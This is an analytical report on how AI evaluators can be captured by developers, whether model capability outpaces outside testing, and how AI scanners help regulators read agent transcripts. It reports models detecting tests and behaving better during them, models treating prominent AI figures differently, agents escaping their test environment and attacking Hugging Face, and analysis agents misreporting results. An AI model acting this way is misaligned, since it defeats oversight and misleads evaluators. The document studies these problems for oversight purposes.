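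The law professor James Kwak described a less visible kind of influence in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. The regulators may sincerely believe they are serving the public. An official with a doctorate in machine learning might identify with a developer's scientists, defer to the famous ones, and know some of them as former colleagues.

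Embedded evaluators meet the developer's staff every day. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them apart from staff would make them more independent but less well informed.

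Advisory groups can lean towards an industry because of who sits on them. Von Knebel counts four ethicists among the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI ethics. The group dropped its proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Industry representatives wanted a more positive vision, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight".

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which questions officials consider, in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Ten experts raised the industry's influence on academics, nine its management of information and seven its high status. The counts reflect what specialists worry about and don't measure how often capture happens.

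### Capture or honest agreement

A favourable report does not by itself show capture, because the developer may be right. Daniel Carpenter, who edited with David Moss the book containing Kwak's essay, set a demanding standard: anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that the overseer's decision moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause that shift. Cultural capture often does not meet the last condition, because a company may give evaluators desks without wanting to influence anyone.

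One way to check an evaluator for bias is to see whether its mistakes tend to favour the developer. Suppose a second team reruns the evaluator's work and finds ten errors. If honest errors are equally likely to help or hurt the developer, the chance that nine or more of the ten help it is only about 1%. A lopsided result would show that the evaluator's judgement favours one side, but not why, since an honest evaluator who worked from selected logs could produce the same pattern.

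A body that holds a developer to account can learn more about why an evaluator agrees with the developer by changing the evaluator's incentives and seeing whether the findings change. If the agreement is honest, it should hold when someone else pays. It is also harder for evaluators to skew their judgement if they have to write down, before seeing any results, how many failures would count as unsafe.

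### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

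Under the old rules, plants chose their own auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $480. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

The researchers put half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

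Auditors under the old rules reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, and the new rules cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot fully explain the improvement.

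About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, though they believed those readings were genuine.

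Plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. It reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. An AI developer would have less reason to change after an honest audit if nobody who read the audit could penalise the company.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. The accuracy bonuses probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when they began. But pollution is easier to re-check than much of what AI auditors study. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. A second AI auditor can rerun an agent's tests if the developer has kept that version, but can only form another opinion, from the same messages, about why the agent attacked a website.

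### Oversight from inside banks and Boeing

Public employees can defer too much to the firms they oversee even when they take no fees from them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. Its president later asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why supervision had failed. One manager told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim's 2009 report described staff who were afraid to speak up and supervisors who deferred to banks and did not pursue problems forcefully.

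Beim also found a common belief that markets would correct themselves and that banks could control their own risks. Many economists who had never worked near a bank believed this too, so honest agreement explains some of the failure, but not the silence of examiners who had doubts. Beim's evidence is limited because he interviewed people after the crash, when they knew what the examiners had missed, and had no comparable group of examiners who worked from outside the banks. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had dismissed, released recordings that she said showed colleagues going easy on Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision.

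The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve work on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had several times failed to pass on important safety information. Boeing had also withheld the results of a simulator test from the FAA. In that test, its pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault, although designers generally assumed that pilots would react within four. Boeing surveyed the employees acting for the FAA in 2016, and of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about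 the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing said it had learned hard lessons from the crashes and changed its approach to safety. The FAA's acting head defended delegation, telling senators in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation in 2020, but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with them.

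| Overseer | Who pays | Who controls most of the evidence | Contact with the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old rules | The plant | The auditor, who can take measurements | About three days a year |
| New York Fed examiner | The central bank | The bank | Daily |
| Boeing employee acting for the FAA | Boeing | Boeing | Daily |
| METR evaluator at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic | Regular |

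METR's position at Anthropic is closest to a bank examiner's, except that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Anthropic does not pay METR's evaluators, so the main dangers are that they will absorb the company's culture and depend on it for information.

### What ties AI evaluators to developers

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it appeared as an open letter on 18 September. They asked that evaluators disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, they said, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with those organisations, or make payment depend on the findings. The signatories also wanted funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and more than one evaluating organisation inside each company. They did not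 ask developers to stop paying evaluators. Some signatories work for organisations that would do the evaluating, so they have an interest in the terms, although the terms would also restrict those organisations.

On the same day, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's products to do well, and it appears not to meet the letter's condition on other business.

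Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly. It explains that the work is urgent and says money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust them, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That aim is sensible but does not remove the conflict of interest. Accenture could reduce it by publishing the value of both contracts and keeping the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from the joint business.

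METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a wider complaint about the Forum's twelve member organisations. He argues that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to oil companies' investors funding the groups that inspect oil companies.

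A donor several steps away has much less control over a report than a client who can cancel a contract. But if most evaluators share a few donors and former employers, they may also share assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes a good test. Staff should ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

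In November, METR published a study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, which METR disclosed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, links to the disclosures and criticises AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, because evaluators need only state whether their staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. METR could correctly answer "no". The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

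It is hard to tell whether the job talks influenced the study, partly because nobody can be sure which result Anthropic wanted. Boise State Public Radio says the reported speed-up alarmed some people in the field, which could lead to stricter rules, but it might also have impressed investors. The evaluator could have avoided this doubt by withdrawing from the study or postponing the talks.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has ties to both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic as an investor. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a report in The Information that Anthropic invested $1 million and that an OpenAI executive later proposed to buy Goodfire for more than $5 billion. That was over four times its valuation in February 2026. Goodfire's managers reportedly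 thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

Their refusal is some evidence that OpenAI does not control them through money. But a company that hopes to sell to several developers has a reason not to offend any of them, and a later offer might succeed. thezvi thinks the assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire could instead lead to a harsher report on OpenAI, its rival. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not exclude Goodfire because of it.

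Even an evaluator with no financial ties to a developer depends on it for future access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor, so one that asks too much may get less access next time than a more accommodating one. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, sees a warning in the company's description of its assessments as "collaborations", but the word is weak evidence, because an honest auditor also has to cooperate with staff.

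### Which remedies would work

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels would be about $10 million to $50 million from each of the largest. An independent non-profit would run the fund, but it would be started through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, so the companies might still influence who sits on the board. As with the proposed industry regulator, a large developer could also threaten to withdraw its share. A law that made contributions compulsory would remove that threat.

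Duflo and colleagues argue that paying auditors from a common pool achieves little if firms can still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment would stop firms from choosing their auditor but not from bribing one, so it needs re-checks as well, and the fee must cover the cost of an honest audit. Re-checks on their own also fail, because a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor new clients.

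Having a third party assign evaluators is harder in AI than in pollution control, because an expert on cyberattacks may not be qualified to evaluate biological risks. The third party could choose at random among several qualified evaluators in each subject. However, the ban on working at two developers at once, which came up in the October negotiations, would leave each evaluator dependent on one developer for access.

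Re-checks of AI evaluations would have to cover a larger share of the work than in Gujarat, because each evaluator writes fewer reports. If each plant had a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have an 89% chance of being re-checked at least once. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that slanted three reports a year would have only a 49% chance. Raising that to 89% would require re-checking more than half of all reports. With so few frontier developers, this might be affordable, provided the second team got the same access as the first.

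Rotation limits friendships and dependence on one client. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it, and companies listed in Britain already have to change auditors after a set period. Gujarat's old rules stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still filed false reports because the next client would also choose its own auditor. Rotation also wastes expertise. If an evaluator needs six months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up half of a one-year posting but only a sixth of a three-year one.

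A cooling-off period, which bars an evaluator from joining the developer for a year or two, would have dealt with the job talks during METR's study. Von Knebel warns that such rules make it harder to recruit talented people because the rules limit their later careers. This recruitment problem could be serious in AI. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and many people with that experience got it at developers.

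Excluding everyone with ties to a developer could make audits worse. Suppose a former OpenAI engineer would find 80% of the faults in a monitoring system but, out of loyalty, leave out a tenth of what she found. She would still report 72% of the faults, while an outsider with no ties might find only 40% and report them all. The outsider would be the better choice only if the engineer suppressed more than half of her findings. Nobody can measure how much she suppresses without re-checking her work, so an institution that relies on people like her must also pay for re-checks.

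American heart specialists use a milder rule than exclusion when they write treatment guidelines. As Bak-Coleman describes it, a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI audit could work the same way. The former OpenAI engineer would design and run the tests, and colleagues without ties to any developer would decide what the report concluded. Those colleagues would need enough expertise to notice if she had left something out.

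## Whether the gap grows as systems become more capable

An independent auditor is of little use if its tests are too easy or the model can detect that it is being tested. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that four scholars on a September 2026 panel said the tools for verifying what AI can do are not keeping up. Testing the broader claim, that developers' systems improve faster than outsiders' ability to check them, requires measuring both.

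One way to measure whether the gap grows is to compare the longest tasks AI models can usually complete with the longest tasks for which outsiders have a reliable test, both measured in the time a human expert would need. Suppose the tasks models can complete lengthen eightfold a year, while the longest available tests only double in length. The ratio of task length to test length then grows fourfold each year. If the longest tests were initially eight times as long as the models' tasks, after 18 months models could complete tasks as long as the longest tests, because 4^1.5 = 8. If the tests also lengthened eightfold a year, the ratio would stay the same and the gap would not grow by this measure.

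Length measures only part of the gap, which includes shortfalls in information, expertise and resources. These need not grow or shrink together. For example, a new disclosure law could close much of the information gap in the same year that models become harder to explain.

### The limit of METR's tests

METR has the best-known measurements of task length. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

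In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. The Decoder reported that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so a single faulty task changes the success rate on long tasks by 20 percentage points. In March, METR (2026) had found that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models.

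Longer tests also need more human work. If METR timed three experts on each of 20 tasks that take 16 hours, the experts would work 960 hours in total. Tasks eight times as long would take them 7,680 hours, or about four and a half years of full-time work for one person. An evaluator whose budget doesn't grow as fast as the length of the tasks has to time fewer of them or rely on experts' estimates, as METR already does for some tasks.

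METR has since raised the limit on the length of task it can measure. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks, though its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the newest models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. If that is right, the limit of METR's tests rose from 16 hours to about 40 or more in six months. Outsiders' tests may go months without improving and then improve sharply when someone pays for new ones, so the gap on a single date can look smaller or larger than the trend.

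In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that models are improving this fast at real work. He argues that such tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and cites internal OpenAI and Google data showing models completing much shorter tasks. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. If Naam is right, the expertise gap is growing more slowly than the chart suggests. But his data come from developers, and he notes that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, so outsiders depend on developers' records even to learn how fast the gap is growing.

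METR's November study of Anthropic shows how much those records can matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration is clearer when the unreleased models are included. This is evidence of an information gap, which Anthropic could close by publishing the results.

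### Models that recognise a test

A longer test does not help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators "I think you're testing me" during a clumsy test of political flattery.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI systems being tested from 333 records of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Some of Anthropic's improvement probably reflects model size, because its lowest score came from a small model.

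These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. A model working on a task may never consider the question, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. They also have to assume that the models answered honestly.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they removed passages noting that it might be in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The experiments used different models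 and measures, so both results could be right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

The difference matters a great deal to the regulator with 3,000 clean tests of an AI agent. Let a be the share of tests that the agent recognises, and b the share of those in which it suppresses an unauthorised action it would otherwise take. If its true failure rate is p, it fails only p(1 − ab) of the tests. The upper bound on p from n clean tests is then

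3 / [n(1 − ab)]

With 3,000 tests, the bound on the real failure rate would be:

| Share of tests the agent recognises (a) | It behaves better in 5% of them | It behaves better in half of them | It behaves better in all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 975 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 500 |
| 80% | 1 in 960 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 95% | about 1 in 950 | 1 in 525 | 1 in 50 |

An agent that recognises nearly every test does little harm to the evidence if it rarely acts on that recognition, but makes most of the tests worthless if it always does. Researchers have much better estimates of how often agents recognise tests than of how often they act on that recognition, and the second rate is likely to vary with the model and the kind of misconduct.

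*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for any very long-term goal.

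Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not let anyone anticipate new problems. The developer holds the records of real use, so the samples have to come from it. An auditor that cannot trust its own tests may therefore become more dependent on the developer's data.

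### Models that recognise the tester

In August 2026 Transluce published a study of whether models also change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models a user's email address and a short description of their background, then set tasks unrelated to the user's identity. The models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests. The 280 real or invented identities included well-known AI figures, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities and ordinary Americans.

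The average effects were small. When Claude thought its user was a well-known figure in AI, it was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the drop was 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion. The researchers found no evidence that she or anyone else had sought this treatment.

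The study then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. In 22 of them, her name lowered the model's confidence, and in 16 the drop was statistically significant. Newer models did not consistently show larger shifts, so the results do not support a simple claim that the effect grows with capability.

Most of the latest models show few signs in their written reasoning that they take the user's identity into account. GLM-4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 64% and 30% of their reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, is an exception. An auditor who has negotiated access to a model's reasoning may therefore learn less from it than a year ago. Steinhardt told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

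An auditor can at least run the same tests under an ordinary name and compare the results, which takes little money or expertise. The study mostly measured what models said about themselves, and a small pilot found no effect on some tasks with clear answers, such as judging whether another model had cheated. The study is better evidence that test conditions matter than that audits are failing.

### Money, staff and computing power

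A developer can run far more tests than the people who check it can. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar on the September panel, said that METR and Redwood had investigated the Hugging Face attack unpaid, using $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI later spent more than $500,000 a day searching for other breaches. At that rate, a six-month search would cost about as much as the UK's AI Security Institute spends in a year.

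Evaluators are also short of time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. It does not measure every model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A team with that much notice might finish one standard evaluation but would have little time to investigate a strange result.

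These figures show a large gap in resources, but finding out whether it is growing would require comparing the same budgets over several years. Kasten expects the shortage of time to get worse, while Britain has promised its institute more money. Parliament or a court could also order a developer to pay for tests and wait for the results, and that requirement would hold however much models improved.

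### Secrets and systems that respond

Rost argues that as systems become more capable, their opacity changes in kind and does not merely increase. He distinguishes six kinds:

| Kind of opacity | What gets in the overseer's way | His example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps the method secret | COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | More than 1,250 medical devices that use AI | Partly |
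| Regulatory | Committees turn legal terms such as "fairness" into technical standards | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count centrifuges | Nuclear inspections as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The system responds to being assessed | AISI's tests of frontier models | No |
| Self-referential | The developer writes and applies its own rules | Voluntary safety commitments | No |

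For Rost, the important difference is whether the system or its developer can respond to oversight. COMPAS does not behave differently when a court reads its code. A model that recognises tests might behave differently during them, and an evaluator with its weights and training logs could still be unable to predict how it will behave for customers. On this view, a forum that wins a long fight for disclosure may find that disclosure is no longer enough to assess newer systems.

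The argument depends on models changing their behaviour when they recognise a test. Rost writes that they detect tests with accuracy approaching 80% and adjust their behaviour in response, but there is much stronger evidence that they detect tests than that they adjust. Self-referential opacity depends on who writes and applies the rules, which governments can change however capable the models are. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules in August 2026, and METR worked at Anthropic from August to October, so there is now some outside scrutiny where there was very little, even though models have improved.

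Rost chose six arrangements for governing AI and rated each on six criteria himself, with no second rater. The most capable systems also had the weakest institutions overseeing them, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions. Voluntary commitments did badly on all six criteria. Of the other arrangements, excluding the nuclear analogy, sentencing tools did badly on three, medical devices on one, the EU Act on three and AISI on four. Rost concedes that ordering the cases by the maturity of their institutions would fit the ratings about as well as ordering them by capability.

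He also proposes a way to tell the explanations apart. A very capable system that does not respond to oversight, such as a model that predicts how proteins fold, should remain governable through disclosure. A less capable system that does respond should be harder to govern. If regulators struggled equally with both, his distinction would be much weaker.

### When checking is easier than producing

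Finding two numbers between 50 and 100 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 is right. Machine-checked proofs apply the same principle to advanced mathematics. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its language, so readers can rely on a proof they could never have found and cannot follow. They still have to check that it proves the theorem they wanted. An AI system could therefore become far better at proofs without making them much harder to check.

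Some claims about an AI agent can be checked without predicting what the agent will try to do. If the developer says that the agent cannot open certain files because the operating system denies it permission, an engineer can check the permissions. That check does not get harder as the agent improves, unless the agent becomes good enough to find a flaw in the software that confines it. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face, so those who hold developers to account should ask what assumptions such a guarantee depends on.

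Models have also improved most at work that is easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train models effectively on coding and mathematics because a computer can score the answers. Progress is slower where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. The regulator needs to know whether an agent will respect its limits at a new customer, which is also hard to score. The expertise gap may therefore stay narrow in judging the agent's finished work but widen in predicting its conduct.

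Designing good tests is still difficult for everyone. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A developer with the best models therefore cannot yet widen the gap by delegating its safety testing to them.

Some of the present difficulty has little to do with capability. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI criticised many tests of deceptive behaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. Without a control, a tester may mistake a model following instructions for one pursuing its own plan. Psychologists learned to avoid similar mistakes in research on apes and language. Evaluators can adopt their methods, and better experiments would improve outsiders' judgement even if models kept getting more capable.

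### Studying a similar model

Outsiders can learn a lot by studying open-weight models. Suppose these models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and the length of the tasks that models can do grows eightfold a year. The open-weight models could then do tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. Researchers studying them would be slightly out of date, but they would be working on the same kind of system and could repeat experiments as often as their budget allowed.

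With an open model, researchers can also train a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes as it runs, and check whether the classifier can distinguish tests of the model from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that this worked at least moderately well in all six models it examined. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model unless the developer allows it.

Open models are useful for learning what kinds of problem to look for, but they are a poor substitute for testing the product a developer wants to sell, because even a similar model may differ in important details. When Zhong and colleagues repeated their study on GLM-5.2, an open model, they again found that well-known AI figures lowered its confidence and its grades. But the largest shifts came from different people, and Askell dropped from first place to 45th.

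Open models are a worse guide to models that developers use only internally. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that trails the release by four months is seven months behind the internal model. At the same invented rate, the internal model could do tasks more than three times as long as the open model could. Open models therefore help most with expertise, which researchers can transfer from one system to another, and least with information about what a developer is running today.

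### Conduct and shared ignorance

Much of what a forum has to judge is the developer's conduct, which doesn't become harder to understand when the model improves. Australia's legislators could judge OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach from the dates alone, however capable the agent was. A regulator can also ask whether the company kept its logs, ran the tests it had promised and let an outsider see the results.

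The US Food and Drug Administration lets the manufacturer of a device that uses AI agree with it in advance on which changes the manufacturer may make without a new review and which would require one. Rost considers this the most transferable idea among his cases. The developer of an AI agent could agree, for example, that giving the agent permission to run code would require a review. Experts would have to help decide which changes require review, and a system that learned to game the rules would defeat their purpose, but an ordinary official could usually tell when a review was required.

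Developers may also understand less of what they build. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as writing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. In METR's study of Anthropic, the company's own researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

As systems become more capable, the gap could narrow because developers and regulators both understand them less well. Suppose a developer can answer 60 out of 100 important questions about today's model and a regulator can answer 20. If they can answer only 35 and 15 about the next model, the gap falls from 40 questions to 20, but the regulator knows less and can learn less from the developer. More disclosure and a larger staff would help with the 20 questions that only the developer can answer, but not with the 65 that neither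 can. The regulator would have to decide whether the system should be in use without those answers.

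## How regulators and courts can use AI to examine AI

Regulators and courts can make up for some of their shortage of staff by using AI themselves. AI institutes and private evaluators already use language models, which are AI models that work with text, to read large records and run tests on other models. Language models can also explain technical evidence about AI to laypeople or argue one side of a dispute about it in front of them, but these uses are still mostly experimental.

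### Reading large records

When an evaluator tests an AI agent, the software keeps a transcript of what the agent wrote and did. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. The AI Security Institute's agent tests produce thousands of transcripts, and its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that average pass rates alone can hide what the agents did.

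*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, describes a method for reading such records with a scanner, a program that looks for a pattern in them. In the paper's example, agents had done unexpectedly badly on 40 hacking puzzles. The team read some transcripts and found agents refusing to take steps that the agents called "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals worded differently, so the team asked a language model to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal. At first the model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so the team rewrote its instructions. A researcher then labelled a sample of transcripts by hand to check the model's labels.

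The guide recommends making a scanner cite the passages it relies on, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. It also recommends repeating the checks whenever the model behind the scanner changes. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) followed the guide and reports that the choice among three models for the scanner mattered.

Public bodies already use such tools. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the centre used them to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. Transluce, one of the groups assessing OpenAI, offers Docent, a tool that summarises, groups and searches transcripts. Transluce used it to find out why one OpenAI coding model did worse than its predecessor on a set of tasks. Docent picked out the tasks where the newer model did worse, compared failed and successful runs of the same task, and summarised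 the differences.

METR and Redwood relied on AI much more heavily when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files. The investigators reassembled the entries into roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for patterns and picked out passages for a person to read.

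To check whether their records were complete, the investigators chose 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They found it much harder to check the analysis, which ran to more than a thousand pages. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team lacked what it now considers key parts of the story until almost the end. Even so, METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

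The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to give future investigators wider access by letting them run AI classifiers over a developer's training data. This could show how often similar incidents happened during training.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a regulator has 70,000 messages between AI agents, and 70 of them show a violation of the rules. Its scanner catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages.

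| | Violations | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 699 | 762 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 69,231 | 69,238 |
| Total | 70 | 69,930 | 70,000 |

Only 63 of the 762 flags, or about 8%, are right, so a regulator that fined a company for every flag would be wrong 699 times. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the scanner as 99% accurate, because it classifies 69,294 of the 70,000 messages correctly.

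The share of flags that are right depends on how common violations are. If v is the share of messages that show a violation, s the share of violations the scanner catches and f the share of other messages it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = s × v / [s × v + f × (1 − v)]

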